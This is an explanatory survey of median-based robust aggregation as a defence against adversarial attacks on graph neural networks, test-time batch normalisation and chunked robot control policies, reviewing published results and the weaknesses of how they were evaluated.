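In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) repeated the local adaptive attacks. Three defences stood out from the rest: the Soft Median and two networks called TWIRLS and ElasticGNN. As the attack budget grew, their accuracy fell in much the same way, and at large budgets all three did worse than an MLP.

Hou and colleagues trace the similarity to a shared objective. A GCN in effect looks for embeddings that minimise the squared differences between linked nodes. The three robust networks minimise, at least approximately, the plain differences:

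$$\text{GCN:}\; \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert f_i - f_j\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{robust networks:}\; \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert f_i - f_j\rVert$$

Here $f_i$ is the embedding of node $i$, and the sums run over the edges. The exact versions also rescale the embeddings by the nodes' degrees. The second kind is an L1 objective, and its solution for a single node with fixed neighbours is a median.

Under the squared objective, a neighbour's pull is proportional to its distance, so a neighbour 100 units away pulls 50 times as hard as one 2 units away. Under the L1 objective, both pull equally hard. This limits the damage from any single outlier, but the outlier's pull never falls to zero, however far away it is.

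If a neighbourhood has five clean members with values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the median is 4. Each false member at 100 raises the median by 0.5, so four of them bring it to 6. These shifts add up well before the breakdown point because they all go in the same direction. With a fifth, there are as many false members as clean ones, and the median jumps to 53.

Hou and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with two-dimensional points, of which 15%, 30% and then 45% were outliers. The geometric median stayed much closer to the true centre than the mean did, but moved further from it as the share of outliers rose. They also measured how far an attack moved the embeddings in real networks, and found that with an L1 objective the shift grew steadily with the attack budget.

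### RUNG and the capped penalty

Their remedy is to let a neighbour's pull fade with distance and eventually disappear. The network, which they call RUNG (for "robust unbiased aggregation"), replaces the plain difference $y$ between two linked nodes with a capped penalty:

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[2mm] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

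For small differences, this penalty is almost the same as the L1 penalty. Beyond the threshold $\gamma$ it is constant, so moving closer to a very distant neighbour does not reduce it. The pull of a neighbour at distance $y$ is $1 - y/\gamma$, which falls from 1 for a very close neighbour to 0 at the threshold.

With $\gamma = 20$, the best estimate for the five clean members stays at exactly 4 when the attacker adds one to four members at 100. Adding a fifth moves it to 100, because the false members are then the tighter of two groups of equal size. The breakdown point is still about one half, but below it the estimate no longer shifts as it does with L1.

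Neighbours within the threshold keep some of their influence. If the attacker adds three members at 15 instead of 100, the estimate moves from 4 to 5. The median would move to 5.5, so the capped penalty reduces the shift but doesn't remove it. Hou and colleagues observed this adaptation in PGD attacks on RUNG, which added edges between nodes with similar embeddings.

RUNG first uses an MLP to compute an embedding $f_i^{(0)}$ from each node's own features. Ten aggregation layers then update it repeatedly:

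$$f_i^{(k+1)} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,\frac{f_j^{(k)}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}} + \lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{j} \frac{W_{ij}}{d_i} + \lambda}, \qquad W_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

The sums run over the neighbours of node $i$. The number $d_i$ is the node's degree, and $y_{ij}$ is the distance between the two embeddings after dividing each by the square root of its degree. An edge with $y_{ij} \ge \gamma$ has weight zero, so the layer in effect deletes it. With $\gamma = 3$, the value in the reported tests, a neighbour at distance 0.5 has weight 1.67, one at distance 2 has weight 0.17 and one at distance 3 has none. (An appendix gives the weights with an extra factor of one half, which is equivalent to doubling $\lambda$.)

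The term with $\lambda$ pulls each node back towards the embedding computed from its own features. The attacker in these tests can change only edges, so that embedding is unaffected. RUNG can therefore use it to distinguish false neighbours from real ones even when the false ones are in the majority, which a median of the neighbours alone could not do.

### RUNG under adaptive attack

The table shows accuracy on target nodes in Cora ML under a local evasion attack that PGD computes separately for each network. The budget is a percentage of the target's degree, so at 100% the attacker may change four edges around a target with four edges.

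| Network | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Soft Median | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| TWIRLS with a threshold | 82.0% | 70.7% | 62.7% | 54.7% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| RUNG with an L1 penalty | 84.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 53.3% | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
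| MLP (ignores the graph) | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

The Soft Median is far more robust than the GCN up to a budget of 100%, so robust aggregation resists this attack. Comparing the two versions of RUNG tests the bias argument most directly, because they differ only in the penalty. They are nearly equal at a budget of 20% and 55 points apart at 200%. A version of TWIRLS that also cuts off distant neighbours falls between them.

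Accumulated bias may not explain all of the L1 networks' decline. Both the Soft Median and the L1 version of RUNG drop steeply between budgets of 100% and 150%. Over that range, a paper with four links goes from four false neighbours to six, which outnumber its five clean members. The gradual losses at smaller budgets fit the bias argument, but the steep drop looks more like an ordinary breakdown. For the Soft Median, the drop matches this count only roughly, because diffusion changes the number of members.

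The MLP ignores edges, so an attack on them cannot affect it, and any defender can get 72.6% accuracy by using it. RUNG beats that figure by 2.7 points at a budget of 20%, ties with it at 50% and falls slightly below it from 100% onwards. These small differences mean little, because the results vary by about 10 points between random splits of the data. RUNG keeps the benefit of the graph when there is no attack, and loses little compared with the MLP under a heavy one.

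Results on other tests point the same way. For global attacks, the budget is a share of all edges in the graph.

| Test | GCN | Soft Median | RUNG | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML, global, 5% | 75.3% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 65.0% |
| Cora ML, global, 20% | 60.9% | 69.5% | 71.8% | 65.0% |
| Cora ML, global, 40% | 48.4% | 58.1% | 65.1% | 65.0% |
| Citeseer, local, 100% | 6.7% | 56.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
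| Citeseer, local, 200% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 61.3% | 69.3% |

RUNG is barely better than the Soft Median against small global attacks, and both are well ahead of the MLP. Robust aggregation is most useful here, because the graph still helps and the defence preserves more of that benefit. On Citeseer, the L1 version of RUNG beat the capped version at small local budgets, by 75.3% to 70.7% at a budget of 20%. The capped version cuts off distant neighbours, which also removes some real ones.

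RUNG's advantage held on a much larger citation network with about 170,000 papers. When the attacker changed 10% of the edges, RUNG had 61.2% accuracy, the Soft Median 50.1% and the GCN 41.8%. RUNG was also more accurate on Citeseer when the attacker added 100 new nodes with edges to existing ones, with 51.1% accuracy compared with 38.9% for the Soft Median.

RUNG's robustness comes only partly from its aggregator. When Hou and colleagues put the same edge weights into an ordinary GCN, accuracy on Cora ML under a 40% global attack was 56.5%, compared with 65.1% for RUNG. A GCN multiplies the embeddings by a new matrix in every layer, so two nodes that look very different in one layer may look similar in the next, and a false edge between them can go undetected. RUNG, by contrast, does all of its learned processing before the first aggregation. Adversarial training further raised RUNG's accuracy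 under the 40% attack to 69.1%.

### Has anyone attacked RUNG hard enough?

Hou and colleagues also tested their own network, RUNG, with an adaptive attack aimed directly at it. At a global budget of 40% on Cora ML, RUNG kept 77.9% accuracy when the false edges were computed on an ordinary GCN, but nearly 13 points less under the adaptive attack. A transfer test alone would therefore have greatly overstated its robustness.

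The results still need a stronger test for two reasons. The first is the threshold in the edge weights. An edge between very different nodes has a weight of exactly zero, so the gradient that PGD receives through that weight is also zero, whether or not the edge would become useful in combination with others. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend switching off such thresholds while computing the gradient, as they did for the Soft Median's filter. Hou and colleagues don't mention doing this when they describe their attack.

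Doubling the budget from 100% to 200% lowers RUNG's accuracy on Cora ML by only 1.4 points. Such a small effect from a larger budget is a symptom of gradient masking, but it may instead come from the way RUNG handles false edges. A false edge with zero weight still raises the target's degree $d_i$, and in the update formula a higher degree weakens the neighbours' influence relative to the node's own features. Many such edges would therefore push RUNG towards the predictions of its internal MLP, and its accuracy does level off close to that of an MLP. On Citeseer, accuracy keeps falling, from 67.3% to 61.3%.

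A brute-force search around each target would help decide between these explanations, because it doesn't depend on gradients, and RUNG has no PageRank step to slow it down. The choice of attack matters in general. In one comparison in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), with budgets of one to five, PGD had an average rank of 4.93 and the older greedy attack Nettack 2.20, where 1 is the most effective. RUNG's figures in the tables come from its own designers and from PGD, so they are best read as upper bounds that another attack might lower.

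### Graph defences in 2026

Adaptive evaluation had still not become routine by late 2026. *RGDM* (2026), which augments a damaged graph before another network trains on it, describes attacking first and defending afterwards as a widely adopted practice that may not reflect an attacker who knows the defence. An appendix therefore adds attacks on the augmented graph. The defence still improved accuracy under these attacks, but the paper limits its conclusion to the attacks and budget tested. *GJDNet* (2026) reports stable accuracy on Cora under Nettack, while the accuracy of a GCN and a similarity filter dropped sharply after two edges were changed. Nettack chooses its edges with a simplified GCN, so unless someone adapts it, such a result is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who targets the defence.

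Newer comparisons usually represent robust aggregation with MedianGCN, which takes the median of the neighbours' embeddings. In *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026), it was more stable than ordinary graph networks under an edge attack called SGA, but well behind the paper's own method. The median can only use the neighbours it receives, which is a weakness when an attacker may have altered the neighbourhood. The paper's method depends less on the neighbourhood because it retrieves relevant nodes from elsewhere in the graph.

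SGA is a lenient test, though, because it computes its changes on a simplified substitute network. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues had compared it with a direct attack on a GCN on Cora ML. With a budget equal to the target's degree, SGA succeeded on 82% of targets and the direct attack on 96%. The gap could be larger for a network that behaves less like the substitute.

*Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026) compares MedianGCN with an aggregator that uses expectiles. An expectile minimises squared errors, like the mean, but gives different weights to errors above and below it. One neighbour's extreme value can therefore move it arbitrarily far, so it lacks the median's bounded influence. The paper tests robustness by removing links between nodes with the same label and adding links between nodes with different labels. These changes make neighbourhoods less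 informative, but they are not designed to defeat a particular network. The paper's theorems do not cover perturbed graphs.

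## Batch normalisation: replacing the batch mean with a median

Batch normalisation averages over all the images in a batch. An attacker who submits some of those images can shift the average and so change the network's predictions on other people's images. A median looks like a good defence here because only the attacker's images are corrupted.

### Statistics from the test batch

An image network computes a set of feature maps, called channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers called activations. For every activation $z$ in channel $c$, a batch normalisation layer computes

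$$z' = \gamma_c\,\frac{z - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \beta_c$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ in training. (In practice, a tiny constant prevents division by zero.)

A deployed network normally uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training. These no longer fit if the new images differ systematically from the training images, for example because of fog or sensor noise. *Test-time adaptation* updates the deployed network with the unlabelled images it receives. The simplest version recomputes $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ from each incoming batch. With 200 images and feature maps of 32 by 32, the mean for one channel is taken over 204,800 values. TENT, a widely used method, also adjusts $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ to make the network's predictions more confident.

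Adaptation can greatly improve accuracy on corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), recomputing the statistics in batches of 32 raised average accuracy on six kinds of corruption from 68.5% to 82.3%. Larger batches gave better results in all 12 conditions tested, so an operator has a reason to pool images from many users.

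### An attack through other people's images

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the Distribution Invading Attack, which exploits this pooling. The attacker wants the network to give a chosen wrong label to someone else's image but cannot alter that image.

1. Add some malicious images to the batch.
2. Run the whole batch through the network, which recomputes its statistics.
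3. Measure the loss on the victim's image, using the label the attacker wants.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels of the *malicious* images. It reaches them through the shared mean and standard deviation.
5. Change the malicious images to lower the loss, and repeat.

The attacker uses PGD, but measures the loss on one image and changes others. The malicious images don't have to resemble any original, so in the main experiments their pixels could take any valid values. When 5% of the batch was malicious, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet. The attacker needs to know the network's parameters and see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might.

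### MedBN: a median with an ordinary spread

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replace the mean in every batch normalisation layer with a median. The network needs no retraining. For each channel, MedBN does the following:

1. Take the median $\eta_c$ of the activations from every image and every position.
2. Compute the spread around it, $\rho_c^2 = \mathrm{mean}\left((z - \eta_c)^2\right)$.
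3. Normalise with $\eta_c$ and $\rho_c$ in place of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$.

The second step still uses a mean, so one outlier can inflate the spread. For example, if a channel has the activations 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, an attacker can inflate the spread by replacing the 2 with 100.

| Statistics | Centre | Spread | Normalised value of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either version, no attack | 4 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
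| Mean, attacked | 23.6 | 38.2 | −0.46 |
| Median, attacked | 5 | 42.5 | 0.02 |

The median moves only from 4 to 5, but the spread grows thirtyfold, so MedBN leaves the four clean activations with almost the same normalised value. Ordinary batch normalisation does this too, but it also shifts them all below zero, a shift that MedBN mostly prevents.

The gradients of the median and the spread differ in the same way. The median $\eta_c$ passes a gradient back only through the middle of the sorted activations. The spread still has a gradient through the others, since raising any other activation $z$ changes $\rho_c^2$ at a rate of $2(z - \eta_c)/n$, where $n$ is the number of activations. An attacker who follows the exact gradient therefore learns how to squeeze or stretch the clean activations, but learns almost nothing about how to shift them.

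### The theorem and its proof

Park and colleagues support the design with a short theorem about $n$ numbers, $m$ of which are chosen by an attacker. The theorem restates the breakdown points of the mean and the median. An attacker who controls one value can move the mean without limit, but cannot do this to the median while controlling fewer than half of the values.

If an attacker sets $m$ of the $n$ values in a batch to $L$ above the clean mean, the batch mean rises by $mL/n$, which has no limit even with $m = 1$. If $m < n/2$, more than half of the values are clean, so the median cannot be above the largest clean value or below the smallest, because more than half of all values would then lie on one side of it. The attacker can therefore shift the median by at most the width of the range of clean values.

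The proof is correct, but it does not cover a whole network. It leaves out the spread, and it assumes that the clean values are fixed, which is true only in the first normalisation layer. Once the attacker has changed the statistics there, the network normalises the clean images differently, which alters the activations they pass to the next layer. In deeper layers, the attacker may therefore have influenced every value used to compute the median.

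The mean is also less vulnerable in this setting than the theorem suggests, because batch normalisation divides by the standard deviation. If the attacker moves a share $p$ of the activations very far away together, the normalised clean activations approach $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a share of 20%, this limit is −0.5, even though the mean itself can move arbitrarily far.

### Attack success and clean error

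Park and colleagues tested MedBN on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Each batch of 200 images included 40 malicious images for the two CIFAR sets and 20 for ImageNet-C. The table gives results for networks that only recompute their statistics. A targeted attack succeeds if the network gives the victim's image the label the attacker chose, while an indiscriminate attack tries to raise the error rate on all the clean images in the batch.

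| Test set and statistic | Targeted attack success | Error under indiscriminate attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, mean | 83.9% | 31.0% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, median | 19.2% | 22.3% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, mean | 91.8% | 59.8% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, median | 2.8% | 48.6% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C, mean | 97.8% | 81.5% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet-C, median | 0.4% | 69.7% | 69.6% |

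The median blocks most targeted attacks and lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.9 points. It protects less well against indiscriminate attacks on the CIFAR datasets, which still raise the error by 7 to 8 points. MedBN also worked in a test of labelling every pixel in street scenes, with one malicious image in each batch of three. Targeted attacks on a single pixel succeeded 69.2% of the time with the mean and never with the median.

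On CIFAR-10-C, a simpler change did about as well as the median. If the network keeps the ordinary mean but gives 80% of the weight to its previous statistics and 20% to those of the new batch, targeted attacks succeed 18.2% of the time. Combining this moving average with the median lowers the figure to 8.7%. On ImageNet-C, attacks succeed 0.4% of the time with the median, compared with 11.0% with the moving average. A moving average also adapts more slowly when conditions change.

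Park and colleagues also tried a robust measure of spread, the median of the absolute distances from the median. On CIFAR-10-C, it cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 19.2% to 2.9% but raised the clean error from 15.2% to 18.4%. On ImageNet-C, it raised the clean error from 69.6% to 85.1%. They kept the ordinary measure of spread because of these increases in error.

### A bounded shift can still change a label

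The theorem guarantees only that the median's shift is finite. To see how large the shift can be, suppose a share $p$ of the activations is malicious and the attacker puts all of them on the high side. The median then moves to the point below which a share $1/(2(1-p))$ of the clean activations lies. With 40 malicious images out of 200, this is the 62.5th percentile of the clean activations, which is 0.32 standard deviations above their mean if they follow a normal distribution.

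A clean activation that was 0.2 standard deviations above the centre now falls below it, so its normalised value changes sign. If the network's decision depends on that sign, the label changes too. This can happen even when the malicious activations are not outliers. If they all lie one standard deviation above the clean mean, they move the mean by 0.2 standard deviations and the median by 0.32. The median moves less than the mean only if the malicious activations are more than about 1.6 standard deviations away from the clean mean.

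The next table compares this calculation with the success of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C.

| Malicious images out of 200 | Largest median shift in one channel (standard deviations) | Success with mean | Success with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 80 | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

The attacker controls a minority of the batch in every row, so the theorem applies, at least in the first layer. The attack's success rate against the median still rises steadily to 38%. Bounded shifts add up, as they do in graph networks, and here they can also accumulate across layers. MedBN's advantage in these tests comes from smaller shifts, which do not follow from the theorem.

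### The adaptive attack

The attacker in these tables already has full knowledge of MedBN and computes gradients through the median. Park and colleagues also designed an attack they call adaptive, which adds the term $|\mathrm{med}(\text{malicious}) - \mathrm{med}(\text{clean})|$ to the attacker's objective to keep the median of the malicious samples close to that of the clean ones. They tested it on networks that adapt with TENT.

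| Targeted attack | Success with mean | Success with median |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 72.4% | 18.4% |
| Only the network's initial parameters | 53.7% | 11.2% |
| Full knowledge, medians kept close | 31.9% | 7.5% |

The adaptive attack does less than half as well as the ordinary one, at 7.5% compared with 18.4%. An attacker could drop the extra term and return to the ordinary attack, so the lower figure is not evidence of greater robustness. The term might help against a defence that detects and removes outliers, but MedBN doesn't do that. If the malicious and clean activations have the same median, the whole batch has that median too, so an attacker who fully satisfies the term cannot shift the median.

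A better adaptive attack would instead place the malicious activations just beyond the clean median, where they shift it most for the smallest perturbation. It would also use the mean's gradient in the backward pass. No such attack was tested, so the 18.4% may partly reflect gradient masking.

### Later attacks

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that changes the label only of images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern. Nguyen and Nguyen avoided the median's gradient by computing the attack on the original network with ordinary batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10-C, with a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time against ordinary normalisation, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method, and 72% to 84% of the time against MedBN.

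Nguyen and Nguyen conclude that MedBN works mainly by masking gradients. Masking may explain part of MedBN's success in the earlier tests, but their experiment differs from those tests in too many ways to establish whether it does. Their attacker supplied half of each batch, so the clean images had no majority, and the victims' images carried the trigger. Park and colleagues gave the attacker at most 40% of the batch and left the victim's image untouched. MedBN also lowered the success of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack by 5 to 16 points, which masking cannot explain because the attack never used MedBN's gradients. A fairer test would run the same transfer attack with the attacker supplying 20% of the batch and the victims' images left untouched.

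Attackers can also bypass the batch statistics. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, inserted whole batches of poisoned images between the clean ones, so the damage came from lasting updates to the network's parameters. If the entire batch is malicious, a median over it has no clean majority to rely on. Their attacker could not see other users' images or the network's current parameters, but supplied half of all inputs and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised TENT's error on clean CIFAR-10-C images from 19.7% to 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for a network that does not adapt.

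Other adaptation methods were harder to poison, and Su and colleagues argue that earlier white-box tests overstated the risk. Ignoring uncertain predictions and training on randomly altered copies of each image reduced the error from 73.9% to 20.1% without a robust aggregator. But *R.I.P* (2024) describes a black-box attack that exploits such random alterations to make a continually adapting model collapse over time.

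Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, say that adversarial test streams have still been studied relatively little. Their defence aggregates over altered copies of each image instead of over the batch. It discards the copy whose features agree least with the others and takes a weighted average of the remaining copies' predictions. It made several adaptation methods more robust, but only against attacks computed in advance on a substitute model. How it would perform against an attacker who targets the weighting itself remains an open question.

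## Robot control: the median of overlapping action predictions

Many robot controllers now predict each movement several times before carrying it out. A controller can therefore take the median of these predictions, which are made at different times, whereas MedBN takes its median over images that arrive together. The median can resist an attacker who disturbs the camera only now and then, because this corrupts a minority of the predictions, but a patch that stays in view corrupts all of them.

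### Action chunking

A policy is a network that controls a robot. It receives observations, such as camera images and joint positions, and outputs an action, such as a target position for each joint. With *action chunking*, the policy predicts a whole sequence of future actions from one observation. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, raised the average success rate on two simulated tasks from 1% to 44% by predicting 100 actions at a time instead of one. Nearly every large robot policy since then has used chunks, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*

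A robot that finishes each chunk before looking again can move jerkily. Zhao and colleagues therefore query the policy at every step, so that the chunks overlap and each moment has several predictions. *Temporal ensembling* combines these in a weighted mean:

$$a_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_t^{(i)}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-mi}$$

Here $a_t^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th prediction for moment $t$, and $m$ sets how quickly the weights fall. Zhao and colleagues number the predictions from the oldest, so the oldest gets the most weight, whereas the system in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) favours recent ones. The order matters little when $m$ is small. With $m = 0.01$ and eight predictions, the largest weight is only about 7% above the smallest.

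Temporal ensembling added 3.3 points to the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' policy. But in *Boundary Fragility in Chunked Robot Manipulation and Post-Training* (Zhou, 2026), it lowered one robot model's success rate from 87.2% to 75.0% when observations arrived 100 milliseconds late. Some policies don't use it and discard the unused actions in each chunk, so they have no overlapping predictions to take a median of.

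### Median Temporal Ensembling

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) keeps the overlapping predictions but takes the median of each coordinate. The change is one line of code, requires no retraining and adds almost no computation. In the main set-up, each chunk has 15 usable steps and the policy produces a new chunk every two steps, so each step has seven or eight predictions.

The median's usual guarantee applies separately at each moment. If an attacker has corrupted $q$ of the $M$ predictions and $2q < M$, each coordinate of the median stays within the range of the clean values. The median therefore tolerates up to three corrupted predictions when $M$ is seven or eight.

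For example, seven predictions put the gripper at 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 millimetres along one axis. The mean and the median are both 13. If an attacker changes the three lowest values to 100, the unweighted mean rises to 51.1, while the median rises to 16, the largest clean value. If there is also an eighth prediction of 17 and the attacker changes the four lowest values to 100, the median is the midpoint of 17 and 100, which is 58.5.

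Such ties arise even when the attacker corrupts fewer than half of the queries. In Jiang's main attack, the attacker corrupts a run of consecutive queries in every seven. If each run is three queries long, a moment covered by eight predictions can have four corrupted ones, because eight consecutive queries can include parts of two runs.

Jiang checked the guarantee at 53,704 moments that had at least one corrupted prediction but a clean majority. The median never left the range of the clean predictions, while the weighted mean left it 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the test. When there were equal numbers of corrupted and clean predictions, the median left the range 71% to 84% of the time.

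Because the median is taken separately for each coordinate, the robot almost never carries out an action that any single query proposed. In one test, the median matched a complete prediction only 0.03% of the time. It was still close to a complete prediction, and medoids, which always choose a complete prediction, did not do significantly better. With two of every seven queries corrupted, using only the newest prediction succeeded in 48% of 50 episodes, compared with 60% for the weighted mean and 88% for the median.

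### Success rates with and without an attack

All of Jiang's tests were in simulation, mostly with diffusion policies, which generate a chunk by gradually removing noise from random values. The attacker ran 200 steps of PGD on each selected observation, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. The table gives success rates first with the weighted mean, then with the median, when the policy generates a new chunk every two steps.

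| Corrupted queries out of every seven | Can into bin: mean → median | Nut onto peg: mean → median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% |
| 2 | 60% → 90% | 86% → 90% |
| 3 | 33.5% → 67.5% | 67% → 84% |
| 4 | 22% → 30% | 41% → 60% |
| 5 | 8% → 14% | 38% → 38% |

Many of these figures come from only 50 episodes, and repeating one such test shifted the result by 8 points. The result for the can with three corrupted queries is more reliable because it comes from 200 pairs of episodes, with the same starting conditions within each pair. In 78 pairs, the robot succeeded with the median but not with the mean, and the reverse happened in 10.

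The median can still have an advantage when the guarantee no longer holds. With four of every seven queries corrupted, the clean predictions hardly ever have a majority, but the median still adds 19 points on the nut task. It falls outside the range of the clean predictions, but by much less than the mean does.

On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the score is the share of the target that the block covers. The median raised this score by 10 to 20 points with a convolutional network and by 4 to 8 with a transformer. The cube-lifting task was so easy that the attack never caused a failure with either aggregator. Across 25 combinations of task, settings and corruption level, the median was never worse than the mean and was significantly better in 15.

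Without an attack, the two aggregators had the same success rate in five of eight configurations. The median was 4 points worse on the can task with a new chunk every three steps, and about 7 and 2 points better on the two PushT networks. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The median also helped when a camera fault produced blank frames. With two of every seven queries blank, it raised success on the can task from 51% to 69%. The gain was smaller than under attack because a policy given a blank frame often proposes a wrong action within the range of clean actions, which the median does not exclude as an outlier.

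### Stronger attacks on the median

The attacker in these tests knows the aggregator and the query schedule, but uses PGD to maximise the policy's own loss. The gradients do not pass through the median, so the median cannot mask them, but the attack is also not designed to exploit the median's weaknesses.

Jiang varied the number of PGD steps in the attack on the can task, with two of every seven queries corrupted. The median recovered 82% of the lost success at 50 steps, 75% at 200 and 78% at 500. This suggests that the gain does not depend on the attack being poorly optimised, at least for that policy.

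The median was less effective for a policy of the kind Zhao and colleagues designed. Under the usual 200-step attack, the policy failed every episode with both the mean and the median. When Jiang reduced the attack to 20 steps, with two of every seven queries corrupted, the policy succeeded in 1% of episodes with the mean and 59.5% with the median.

Jiang also built an oracle attacker, which sets the corrupted predictions directly instead of altering images. It can move the median only within the range of the clean predictions. One version pushes the median as far as possible at each moment, and the other keeps pushing it in the same direction.

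| Task, three of every seven queries corrupted | Farthest push at each moment | Steady push in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Can into bin | 95.5% | 88% |
| Nut onto peg | 83.5% | 65% |

Small shifts in one direction add up over time, as false neighbours do in a graph. Across all four tests, the success rate under the oracle ranged from 65% to 97.5%, so choosing values within the clean range was never enough to make the task fail outright.

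On the nut task, the robot succeeded 65% of the time under the steady push and 84% under PGD, even though PGD could also exploit ties. A PGD attack that aimed for a steady drift might therefore push the median's scores below those in the main results. It would have less control over the predictions than the oracle, but could exploit the moments when the guarantee fails. Jiang did not test that combination.

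### Patches that affect every prediction

The shared-shift limit applies here too. If an attack shifts every prediction for a moment equally, any aggregator that moves with its inputs, such as the mean, the median or the medoid, passes the whole shift on to the robot. A patch fixed in the scene comes close to this, because it appears much the same in every query. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) optimised such patches with PGD to work at different sizes, angles and viewpoints. The median gave essentially no protection against their released patch in Jiang's test. The robot succeeded 19% of the time with either the mean or the median, and the outcome differed in only three of 200 pairs of episodes.

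Checking whether the predictions agree doesn't detect a shared shift, because it leaves the differences between them unchanged. Jiang tested two monitors that raise an alarm when overlapping predictions disagree. When a patch reduced the policy's success rate to 4%, one monitor never raised an alarm and the other raised one in 2% of episodes.

A defence against such a patch has to change the predictions themselves. Jiang trained the policy's image encoder on patched images. On the can task, this raised success under the released patch from 17.5% to 53.5%. When the attacker optimised a new patch with a larger step size, success was 2.5% without the training and 9.5% with it.

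Jiang contrasts this collapse with the median's steady results, but those results come from attacks on a minority of queries. The trained encoder brought no significant benefit against such attacks but was far better than the median against the released patch, so the two defences protect against different attacks.

Encoder training has also had some success on a real robot arm. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, learned a change to the encoder that made it more robust on some tasks, then applied that change to policies for other tasks. Against printed patches, this raised the arm's average success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%.

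### Filtering an agent's observations

A controller can also use a median with a single observation, either before or after the policy runs. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) applies median smoothing, used earlier for object detection, to the actions of a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent proposes an action for each of several noisy copies of the same observation, and the method takes the median of these actions. An altered observation therefore affects all of them.

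*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested filters on the observations instead. The median filter replaces each number in the observation with its median over the last five steps. The paper also tested an outlier filter, which clips values too far from recent ones, and, for comparison, a moving average over three steps. The tests used LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and a highway-driving simulator.

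The score in the next table is the agent's average reward over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by its reward without an attack or a defence. A score of 1 means no loss. DQN agents choose from a fixed list of actions, while SAC agents output continuous controls.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Moving average | Median | Outlier clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, one gradient step | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.794 | −0.453 |
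| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | −0.846 |
| Highway, DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.302 |

The median filter helped in the hardest LunarLander test, though less than the moving average. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the perturbations were correlated over time rather than isolated outliers. The attack changed the observation at every step and so corrupted all five members, whereas Jiang's main attack left some queries untouched.

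The two filters also use different windows, so this is an imperfect comparison of the mean with the median. When a value changes steadily, the median of five observations equals the value from two steps ago, while the mean of three equals the value from one step ago. The median filter therefore makes the agent react later. Delay may also explain why both filters roughly halved the highway SAC agent's score, even though the attack alone had not harmed the agent.

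These attacks were a lenient test of the defence, because the attack code receives the policy but not the filter. An attacker who accounted for the filter might do more damage.

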